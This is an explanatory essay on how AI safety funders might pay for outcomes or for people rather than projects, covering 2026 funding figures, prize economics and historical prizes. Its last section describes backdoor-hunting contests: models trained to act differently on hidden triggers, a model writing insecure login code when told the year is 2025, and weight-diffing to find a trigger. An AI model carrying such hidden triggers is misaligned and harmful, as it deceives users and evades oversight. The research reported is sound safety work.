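# Paying for outcomes and funding people in AI safety philanthropy

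## What does it mean to pay for outcomes, or for people, instead of projects?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for work that aims to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It supports technical research, policy work, training programmes and public communication. Most of the money is given as project grants, in which a funder approves a plan and pays for it in advance. Funders have two main alternatives. They can promise to pay for a defined outcome, such as a verified research result or an audience of a given size, and leave others to work out how to produce it. Or they can give money to a person whose judgement they trust, without tying it to a project. Both have precedents in science and development funding.

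### The steps of a project grant

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a published method for detecting deception in language models still works on newer models. She writes an application that sets out the experiment, her qualifications and a budget of $60,000 for six months. A grantmaker, who investigates proposals and recommends which ones the funder should support, judges whether the plan is sound and whether she can carry it out. The funder pays, then she does the work and sends in a report. If the experiment fails, the funder has lost its $60,000, but she has still earned her salary.

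A funder who pays for outcomes judges the finished work rather than the plan or the applicant. It might offer $100,000 for a convincing test of the detection method without needing to know who will attempt the test, what their credentials are, or how they will do it. It does need to describe the result precisely enough to promise money for it, and to have someone who can check whether a submission meets that description.

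A funder that pays for people doesn't require a plan or a deliverable. It gives the researcher $60,000 because of her past work, and she may test the detection method, drop it for a better question or spend half the year reading. The funder can assess only the researcher when it decides on the grant, and at the end it has no agreed product to compare with what she did.

Grants often mix these elements. Julian Hazell was a grantmaker for two and a half years at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) explains that a grantmaker can make the second half of a grant conditional on the applicant reaching certain milestones. This adds a small outcome payment to an ordinary project grant.

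### Push funding, pull funding and their forms

Push funding means paying for effort before anyone knows the result. Project grants and gifts to individuals are both push funding. Pull funding means promising to pay whoever delivers a result, once they have delivered it.

The best-known kind of pull funding is the inducement prize, a sum that a funder announces in advance for whoever first or best meets stated criteria. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a small one in spring 2026. His *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026) offered $10,000, $6,000 and $4,000 for the three best answers to any question on a short list, with a limit of 1,000 words per answer. Entrants could choose their own method, including using language models. Patel also said he wanted to hire a research collaborator, and he planned to judge people only after seeing their work because he could not tell from a thousand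 résumés who was good at synthesising technical arguments.

A bounty is a smaller fixed payment for each delivery of a specified item, such as a replication or a reported flaw. If ten people each deliver an acceptable item, all ten get paid, whereas most entrants for a prize get nothing. In the invented example, a funder could offer $5,000 for each new model on which somebody properly runs the detection method. Audience milestones work similarly for communicators, who get paid when they reach a set level of views, watch time, followers or subscribers.

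An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product that meets a specification, or to top up the price sellers receive for it. It suits products that many customers need repeatedly. For example, a funder might promise to pay a fixed sum on top of the price of each of the first 500 safety audits that meet a written standard, whichever firm carries them out.

Retroactive funding pays for past work based on what it achieved, whether or not anyone promised a payment. The funder doesn't have to specify in advance what they want, because they can judge the finished work. Without a promise, retroactive funding encourages new work only if people come to expect it. Some funders have tried to get money to researchers earlier through impact certificates, which are tradable shares in any prize or retroactive payment a piece of work later earns. An investor who buys one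 gives the researcher money now and takes on the risk that no payment follows.

The basic form of funding people is the unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend on any lawful purpose, with no agreed deliverable. In regranting, a related form, the funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant to others at their own discretion, trusting their judgement of other people's work.

| Arrangement | What the funder specifies | When money moves | Who chooses the method | Who bears the cost of failure |
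|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A plan, a budget and a period | Before the work, sometimes in instalments | The applicant, with the funder's approval | The funder |
| Inducement prize | The winning criteria and the sum | After the judges pick a winner | The entrants | The entrants, including those who do good work and lose |
| Bounty | The item and the price for each one | After each accepted delivery | Whoever delivers | Whoever tries and fails to deliver |
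| Advance market commitment | The product, the quantity and the price or top-up | As buyers take products that qualify | The producer | The producer, who has already paid for development |
| Retroactive funding | Nothing, or only a broad field | After the funder has judged the achievement | The person who did the work | That person, or an investor who bought an impact certificate |
| Unrestricted grant | The recipient | Before any work | The recipient | The funder |

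Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. Pull funding moves the risk of failure from a funder with a large endowment to people who may have very little saved.

### The money that arrived in 2026

The choice between these arrangements was a minor issue for most of the field's history, because the sums were small and a few grantmakers could read most of the proposals. That changed in 2026, when shares in two AI companies became the basis of some of the world's largest charitable holdings.

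Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, priced its shares at $83 each for a stock market listing on 18 November 2026. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. On 26 October, Sataua (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledge could be worth nearly that amount at the latest private share price. At the listing price, it was worth $112 billion, a figure that also appears in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

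None of this money can be spent yet, and Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders may have to wait up to 365 days from 18 November before they can sell all their shares. Canelakes describes two other pools of money. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the closing price of 23 November, and has announced no timetable for distributing it. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion; both estimates assume a share price of $95. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027. Many will probably first move them into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts later and have no annual payout requirement.

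The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held equity and rights to shares worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Patel put the stake at $180 billion, based on OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI then raised new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had received the money by 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Scaled to that valuation, the stake would now be worth about $264 billion, or somewhat less after dilution from new shares.

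The foundation has spent much less. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's founders have not chosen recipients, the OpenAI Foundation lists disease research among its priorities, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share of the Anthropic money. But even a small fraction would be large for this field. One per cent of the founders' pledge at the listing price is $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to its AI safety work in all of 2026. Spending the money well is difficult. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific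 projects, told reporters in an article carried by AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### How many people can judge a proposal?

The figure that comes up most often in this debate is Hazell's March 2026 estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He calls it a "20 minute low-confidence estimate". Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raises his estimate to 70 or 90. He says they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, which is at least several million each, and he estimates tens of millions each for 2026.

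Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team is one example of that load. Mendel (2025), one of the team's three grant investigators in late 2025, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to pass $140 million in 2025. That is about $47 million for each investigator, although generalist colleagues took over the non-technical side of some large grants. Mendel adds that within a year the team had tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants. The team believed that the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same, though this is its assessment of its own grants. If it is right, a shortage of staff, rather than of good projects, had been limiting its grantmaking.

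Hazell saw proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or left in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient, expected a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that with one fewer hire, this money usually sits in an account for another year. His team had also closed an open request for proposals to free staff time for creating new organisations.

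One reader of that post, Marcus Abramovitch, was not persuaded. He roughly calculated that with about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker covers 28 people, or around three organisations of ordinary size. He added that many of their grants are renewals that need little review. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that he should not have counted only people already in the field, because much of the job is bringing in others who would work on AI safety if they had funding. Abramovitch agreed that this takes longer, but thought a surplus of money could equally be a reason for grantmakers to go and do the work themselves.

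The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also asked why Coefficient could not copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on their common-sense judgements. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons: it may want donors other than Coefficient, its next dollar may fall below Coefficient's bar, or its renewal may be waiting in the queue. He also said that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and the search for founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. Another commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient did not investigate less rigorously. Hazell replied in June that funders had already begun to do so.

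Later figures support Mendel's view. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a wider category than his, including security and the training of new people. The organisation committed $168 million in that category in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It reached these totals partly by making larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and partly by shortening investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. So the number of grantmakers does not set a fixed limit on spending. Coefficient still describes staff time as its main constraint, and faster decisions on larger grants leave less attention for small or unfamiliar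 applicants, whom an open prize or bounty would most easily reach.

### The case against ordinary grants, and the reply

Some critics think the problem is the grant itself, and that more staff would not fix it. Austin Chen runs Manifund, a nonprofit platform that mostly funds AI safety projects and has experimented with other ways of paying for them. In his notes for a 2025 talk (Manifund, 2025), he calls grant funding "a command economy" and lists the pitfalls of grants as funders now practise them: they are budgeted by cost rather than value, they are restrictive and very slow, and they produce "funder chicken".

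The complaint about cost is the most fundamental. Suppose a funder would pay $1 million to know whether the deception detector works. The researcher in the example still receives $60,000, because that is what six months of her time and computing cost. If she finds a way to do it in one month, she can justify only a smaller grant. Other researchers can therefore learn from the size of a grant what a project costs to run, but very little about how much anyone wants the answer, which is presumably what Chen means by a command economy. The complaint about restriction is that a researcher who discovers in the second month that a different experiment would be more informative has to ask for permission to switch or carry on with the approved plan. "Funder chicken" seems to mean that each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay.

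Hazell, whose essay does not mention Chen, is responding to a common belief that grantmakers just accept or reject applications. He separates passive grantmaking, which starts from an incoming proposal, from active grantmaking, in which the grantmaker writes up a project that nobody has proposed and looks for a founder to run it. Even in passive grantmaking, the grantmaker can reshape a budget or push an applicant to be more ambitious. Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on other work, such as advising grantees on strategy, writing internal memos and introducing people who might work together.

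Mendel gives the most concrete example. A researcher, Jason Gross, asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel granted $1 million to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software is correct. Both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Hazell's example, which he takes from Coefficient's chief executive, is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time.

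Cases like these matter because many useful projects have no applicant. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* says its grants come mostly from its own research. Chen might answer that announcing a price also helps a funder find people it has never met. But an announced price would not have helped Gross, who made a small request and needed somebody to talk him into a larger one.

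The evidence on this side is a handful of successes described in posts meant to recruit more grantmakers. The people who chose these examples made the grants or work with those who did. Hazell says that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. Failures appear less often, though a commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Chen also has an interest, since his organisation builds the alternatives.

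Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Grants have become faster, at least for some people. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. But Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, so his case is weak evidence of how long an unknown applicant waits. On restriction, the two sides are partly describing the same thing. When a grantmaker reshapes a plan, Hazell sees it as help, while someone who liked the original plan sees it as steering. The complaint about cost still stands. Coefficient now encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries, which raises the costs it covers but doesn't tie the payment to how valuable the work turns out to be.

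The reply does establish that a grantmaker's attention is sometimes worth more than the money that comes with it, which is a reason to use that attention carefully. An outcome payment saves a funder time only if checking the result takes less work than judging a plan, and an unrestricted grant saves time only if the funder, or someone it trusts, already knows the person.

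## When does a promised payment buy more than a grant?

A researcher who applies for a grant usually knows more about her chances than the grantmaker does. She knows whether she has already tried the method and seen it fail, how good her collaborators are and how much time she will give the project. Economists call this asymmetric information. The grantmaker can't rely on how confident she sounds, because weaker applicants have the same reason to sound confident. A promised payment avoids this problem by making researchers bear the risk of failure. Someone who expects to fail would expect to lose money by trying, so she stays away, and the funder doesn't have to judge who is good. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, give this as one reason for pull funding, though they want it to supplement grants rather than replace them.

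The argument for a promised payment holds only if the funder can't predict who will succeed, since otherwise it could pay that person to do the work. As with any outcome payment, the funder must also be able to describe the result it wants and check entries at low cost. For example, a funder could describe a test of whether a deception detector works on newer language models and rerun the winner's code, but it would struggle to specify or check better ideas for AI policy. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, advises agencies to consider prizes when they can define a goal concretely but the means of reaching it are too speculative for an ordinary research contract. The people capable of doing the work must also be able to pay for it themselves and cope with losing.

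### A worked example

Suppose ten teams could each attempt a problem. An attempt costs $60,000 and has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. The funder offers a $1 million prize, which the successful teams share. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so the funder has an 89% chance of getting a solution. It pays only if at least one team succeeds, so its expected payout is about $893,000.

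Grants of $60,000 to each of the same ten teams would cost the funder $600,000 and give the same 89% chance. A funder who knows which teams are capable should therefore give them grants and save nearly $300,000.

Suppose the funder receives 100 applications, ten from these teams and 90 from teams with no chance, and cannot tell them apart. If it picks ten at random, it funds one capable team on average and often none. The chance of a solution falls to about 18%, and the funder still spends $600,000. The other 90 teams don't affect the prize, as long as they know they have no chance and don't enter.

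| What the funder does | Chance of a solution | Expected cost | Cost per expected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a $1 million prize, and ten capable teams enter | 89% | $893,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives ten grants, all to capable teams | 89% | $600,000 | $672,000 |
| Gives ten grants, five of them to capable teams | 67% | $600,000 | $892,000 |
| Gives ten grants at random among 100 applicants | 18% | $600,000 | $3.3 million |

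Funders can usually pick capable teams better than chance, but not perfectly. Grants cost less per solution than the prize once five of the ten chosen teams are capable. But a funder who ends up without a solution also loses what it would have been worth. If that is $5 million, the prize remains the better choice until the funder can pick nine capable teams out of ten. The more a solution is worth, the better the funder must be at picking teams for grants to be the better choice. These figures exclude the cost of judging the entries.

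The example also shows how teams select themselves. A successful team can expect about $446,000 after sharing the prize with any other winners. A 20% chance of that is worth $89,000, which is more than the $60,000 it costs to try. A team with less than a 13% chance would lose money on average. Teams can misjudge their odds, but an overconfident team that fails wastes its own money, and the funder loses only the time needed to reject the entry.

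However, each capable team still has an 80% chance of losing its entire $60,000. A large company can treat that as one bet among many. A researcher with $100,000 in savings would need a prize of about $3.9 million to risk $60,000 on a 20% chance of winning, assuming, as economists often do, that each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. A $1 million prize would therefore attract capable, well-financed teams and miss people who could have solved the problem but couldn't afford the risk.

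Prizes also duplicate effort. In the example there is a 62% chance that at least two teams find a solution, although the funder needed only one. Ten simultaneous grants would duplicate just as much work, but a grantmaker can instead fund capable teams one at a time, up to ten, and stop when one succeeds. That approach has the same 89% chance of eventual success and costs $268,000 on average. It may be very slow, because ten failures in a row would take five years at six months per attempt. Duplication in a prize is partly a way to get a solution sooner, and it is more useful when teams try different methods. If all ten try the same thing, they will tend to fail together, and the true chance of a solution is lower than 89%.

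### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization then estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Advocates of pull funding cite this commitment more than any other example. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, have described its terms and results in detail.

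Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme from 2009. Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi projected a need for 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised to supply a share of that amount earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer each signed up in 2010 for 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million, paid as a top-up on the price of its first doses. The designers tied the money to production capacity because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

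Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model an advance market commitment as a solution to a hold-up problem. A vaccine factory is expensive to build. Once a firm has built one, a government or charity buying for poor countries can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, because the firm would rather sell cheaply than not sell. Firms expect this, so they build too little capacity or never develop the vaccine. Donors can remove much of this risk if they commit, before the firm invests, to top up the price.

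Self-selection played little part in the scheme. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines that covered the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The donors could identify the likely suppliers and needed them to build large factories. The scheme therefore provides little evidence on whether a promised payment can find capable people whom a funder has never heard of. It is more relevant to cases like the 500 safety audits in the previous section, where a firm might hesitate to build a product for a handful of buyers who could later bargain down the price.

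By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, using more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues report that by 2020 more than 150 million children had received it, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial price, each additional year of healthy life cost only $83.

It is less clear how much of this the commitment caused. According to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, the commitment sped up the vaccine's development and distribution by around five years, saving 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues give the same figure for the lives saved by the vaccine itself, but write that "we lack a valid counterfactual" for the commitment. Nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price.

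The five-year figure is close to the authors' estimate from a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi helped countries buy over a similar period without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. This is useful evidence about distribution, but it depends on a single comparison, and any other difference between the two vaccines would distort the result. It can't show that the commitment led to anything being invented sooner, because the comparison starts when each vaccine is already on the market. The authors also argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of faster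 adoption would have justified the scheme. That seems right, but the same argument would justify many other ways of buying the vaccine sooner.

Some activists also objected to the price, saying that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the relevant comparison is the lowest price the firms would have accepted, which nobody outside the firms knew. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. They concede that both firms stayed in when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. Even with a promised payment, the donors faced asymmetric information, in this case about costs.

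Ordinary push funding played a part throughout. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 after receiving substantial push funding. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) review this scheme and the American purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. They also see strong promise in such commitments but a need for other measures alongside them.

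### Driverless cars and private spaceflight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, came closer to testing the self-selection argument. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course in less than ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off, but none got further than about seven miles, so DARPA awarded no prize. In October 2005 it doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's team won. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) attributed this improvement over 19 months to the competition.

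A grantmaker choosing a team in spring 2004 would probably have picked Carnegie Mellon University, whose vehicle had gone furthest in the first race. Stanford, which won in 2005, didn't form its team until July 2004, four months after that first race. But Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third in 2005, and the faster one finished only about 11 minutes behind Stanford's. A grant to Carnegie Mellon might have bought nearly the same result, unless competition made the teams work harder.

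DARPA's Grand Challenge prize reached people whom the agency did not already fund. It drew 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams, and DARPA reported a stream of proposals afterwards from people who had never worked with the agency. To find the best teams, staff assessed 136 videos, visited 118 teams and ran an eight-day qualifying event for 43 semi-finalists. More than 200 people worked on the final two weeks of preparation. The 2005 race cost about $7.8 million to run, nearly four times the prize. Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* gives a DARPA estimate of $22 million for the Grand Challenge, including the prize, though this figure may cover both races.

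Teams that scored well in DARPA's screening, which used a five-minute video of each team's vehicle, also tended to do well in the desert. DARPA could therefore identify many of the capable teams cheaply, but only after they had built something. A funder could copy this by paying for a rough first attempt and then giving grants to the teams that look good, so that teams wouldn't have to finance the whole project themselves in the hope of winning.

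The driverless car prize seems to have worked partly because years of push funding had trained the people who entered. Kay notes that the prizes were a small share of DARPA's own research in this area, and universities and carmakers brought existing expertise to their teams. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) credited the technology's rapid development to the car and computing industries, universities, defence contractors and transport agencies. The races brought researchers together and showed that the task was possible, and people sometimes credit them with creating the industry.

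The Ansari X Prize had a much simpler test. In 1996, the X Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, offered $10 million to the first private organisation to fly a reusable crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered, and Scaled Composites, an American aircraft design company, won in October 2004.

Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win that $10 million, according to Kay. Masten Space Systems also spent more than it could win, putting about $2.5 million into a later contest for lunar landing vehicles and taking home $1.15 million. Kay suggests that teams also compete for knowledge, reputation and future business. The X Prize organisers had counted on something like this. They wanted a purse big enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract the established aerospace companies.

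### What happens across thousands of prizes?

Famous prizes are a poor guide to how often prizes work, because people rarely write about the ones that achieved nothing. Kay chose his three cases from contests widely regarded as successful. A better approach is to examine every prize one organisation offered.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines whether a category of farm machinery attracted more entrants and more patents when the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes in it. The society tested machinery at annual shows between 1839 and 1939 and gave money and medals for the best. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward. The researchers collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents.

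Prizes clearly attracted entrants. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and adding one medal with 12% more. Offering more prizes helped, but raising their average value did not. The prize money was modest, at about a third of the price of one winning machine. Inventors seem to have wanted the society's approval, which they could use in advertising.

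The effect on inventions is less clear. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect on patents over the full century or from 1853 to 1880. They found one only from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In those years, doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%, while a gold medal raised them by 12% to 16%. Medals were also associated with more patents that owners later paid to renew, a sign that the inventions were valuable, but this association weakened when the researchers controlled for prize money.

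The authors trust the rotation years most because in other years the society could offer prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. That is a sensible worry, but it doesn't explain why the estimates for those other years were close to zero. Inventors may have responded better to longer notice, as the authors suggest. The society also sometimes aimed prizes at machinery that was lagging behind, which would have hidden a real effect. Or the result may partly be luck, since it comes from 159 observations and the data for the whole century include only 16 announced gold medals.

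Brunt and colleagues also found no sign that prizes just moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Patents rose even among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which machines farmers needed. However, the data cannot rule out that some inventors held back a patent until a year when prizes were offered for their kind of machine.

Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about another English society, the Royal Society of Arts. It offered nearly 6,000 prizes between 1754 and 1782 but paid out only about a third of them, partly because prizes went unclaimed. The society refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. Khan found that the society tended to offer fewer prizes in the areas where important discoveries later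 occurred. The society eventually described its efforts as "futile" and began to lobby for stronger patents instead.

These two histories are compatible because the societies had different patent rules. The agricultural society let inventors keep their patents, so a prize was an extra reward for work that might also sell. The Royal Society of Arts made inventors choose between a prize and a patent, and those with the best inventions chose to pursue sales instead. Whether people compete for a prize depends on their alternatives as well as their ability. A funder that asks entrants to give up ownership of their work, or to turn down a salary for six months, may lose the people it hoped to find.

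Khan also quotes Henry Trueman Wood, a former secretary of the Royal Society of Arts, who doubted that any committee could predict which technologies would matter. A prize frees the funder from choosing a team, but the funder still has to choose the problem. If it chooses the wrong one, the people best able to solve it will still put themselves forward, but nobody will need their solution.

### Do prizes attract many times their value?

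Advocates often claim that prizes give donors leverage because each dollar of prize money draws in many dollars of private spending. Their favourite example is the Ansari X Prize. Brunt and colleagues put the teams' total spending at more than $100 million, or ten times the purse, while a representative of the prize told Scientific American it was a little over $60 million. On either estimate, much of the money came from one team. If Scaled Composites spent $30 million, the other 25 teams averaged between $1.2 million and $2.8 million each.

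Neither total shows how much the teams would have spent without the prize, and some may have wanted to build spacecraft anyway. The relevant figure for a donor is the additional spending the prize caused, which nobody appears to have measured.

In the worked example, ten teams together spend $600,000 to compete for an expected $893,000, so the donor puts in more than they do. Teams that together spend six or ten times the purse must want something besides the prize money or overestimate their chances. For the space teams, the other rewards included publicity and a possible market for private spaceflight. The National Research Council concluded in *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) that a prize can be small when its goal is close to a market and to what contestants can already do, but must be larger the further away the goal is.

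Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, similarly warned Congress in 2004 that prizes do not change the underlying risks and rewards, and that they must be very large if the goal is risky and expensive, Scientific American reported. Competitors are therefore least likely to spend more than the prize pays, as they did for the X Prize, on problems whose solution nobody can sell, which is where philanthropy is most necessary. A donor who wants an independent test of a deception detector should expect to cover most of the cost, whether through a grant or a prize.

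The leverage ratios that people quote also come from a selected group of prizes. The Ansari prize is well known because someone won it. The $30 million Google Lunar X Prize expired in 2018 without a winner, and most of the prizes on the Royal Society of Arts' lists never drew a claim. A fair average would include contests like these, along with the cost of running them. By DARPA's figures for 2005, organising costs were almost four dollars for every dollar of prize money, and a leverage ratio based on the prize money alone would leave them out.

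Even additional spending is a cost to whoever makes it, and it benefits the donor only if it makes a solution more likely or better. If the worked example had more than ten capable teams, entering would remain profitable on average until 16 had joined. The last six would add $360,000 to private spending, an increase of 60%, but raise the chance of a solution only from 89% to 97%. The prize would have much better leverage by the usual measure, even though most of the extra money would go to attempts that fail or repeat another team's success.

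Whether the effort spent on losing entries matters to a donor depends on whether the entrants already work in the field. A donor may not mind when an aerospace company or a rich enthusiast pays for a losing spacecraft. But AI safety is a small field, and many of the people who could win a technical prize in it already work on the problem. The months they spend on losing entries are taken from research the donor wants to support.

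## What have prizes and bounties for AI safety research produced?

Past AI safety contests have paid out modest sums. The largest total below is $274,000, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving was on course to commit per day on average in 2026. The value organisers got for their money depended mostly on how easily they could tell good entries from bad ones. Software can check a formal proof, but experts can disagree for years about an essay on how to control a future AI system.

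### Proofs and planted secrets

A mathematical proof is the easiest result to check. Its author can write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then confirms every step. Judges only have to check that the theorem means what the funder intended. Few goals in AI safety can be stated as theorems. A funder could pay for a proof that a piece of code never sends a user's files over the internet, but nobody knows how to write "this model doesn't deceive people" as a theorem. Some supporters of prizes suggest formal verification, proving that a system meets a precise specification, but no sizeable AI safety prize seems to have paid for such a proof yet.

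A puzzle's answer is almost as easy to check if the organisers planted it themselves. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest with Dwarkesh Patel that offered $50,000 for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. Jane Street had put them in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose weights anyone can download. (The weights are the numbers, 671 billion in this case, that determine how a model responds.) Each copy behaved normally until its input contained a particular trigger, and entrants had to work out the trigger and its effect. They could download the altered weights or send prompts to the models online, and they had a much smaller model to practise on.

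About 15 people solved the practice model, according to a Jane Street update summarised in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account. The first 15 digits of pi made that model recite the golden ratio. Three people found that the full trigger for the first large model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Given that position, the model worked out the next one. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

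Jane Street could check answers quickly because it knew what it had planted, but entrants could not check their own. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but the company's results contradict this. The entrant who summarised those results had found that the first model wrote a login program that compared passwords in plain text when a line at the top of the conversation gave the year as 2025. It wrote a safer version when the line gave 2026. The effect was repeatable, but it was not the planted trigger. Such findings are easy to reject with an answer key, although somebody auditing a real model might want to know about them.

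Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of graphics processor time to create the backdoors, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another entrant's account. At a plausible rental price of two or three dollars an hour, that would cost $40,000 to $60,000, about as much as the prize money.

It is less clear that the contest improved anyone's ability to find backdoors. One entrant spent about a month studying the large models' responses and internal activity without success. On the last day, the entrant compared the altered weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, noticed that some changes involved text fragments containing the letter O, and gave a list of these fragments to another language model, which guessed the Game of Life. This method requires a clean copy of the model, which a developer worried about a backdoor in its own new model does not have.

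Other researchers had tried the format on a smaller scale. The contest described in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $8,000 between September 2023 and March 2024 for work on revealing flaws planted in an image-recognition network.

### Replications, benchmarks and reported flaws

Checking a replication takes more judgement. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example claims a $5,000 bounty for testing the deception detector on a new model, and reports that it fails. The funder can rerun her code, but someone who knows the method must also check that she implemented it properly, because a careless test can make a good detector look broken. AI safety seems to have had no large replication bounty from which to estimate what this checking costs.

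Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, produce a score automatically. In 2022, a group of researchers offered up to $250,000 in the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The organisers could test this by running each task on models of several sizes, but reviewers still had to decide whether the task mattered. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and no first or second prizes. Google researchers later tried the 11 tasks on a larger model and found that the decline persisted on only four. The original measurements were right, but they covered a range of model sizes that developers soon exceeded.

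SafeBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for new benchmarks. Judges chose the winners because there is no automatic way to score how useful a benchmark will be. The winners included Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether someone can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Government AI safety institutes have used both, but some of that use came before the award, and both benchmarks had been public for months when the judges chose them. SafeBench may have encouraged this research or just rewarded university groups for benchmarks they would have published anyway.

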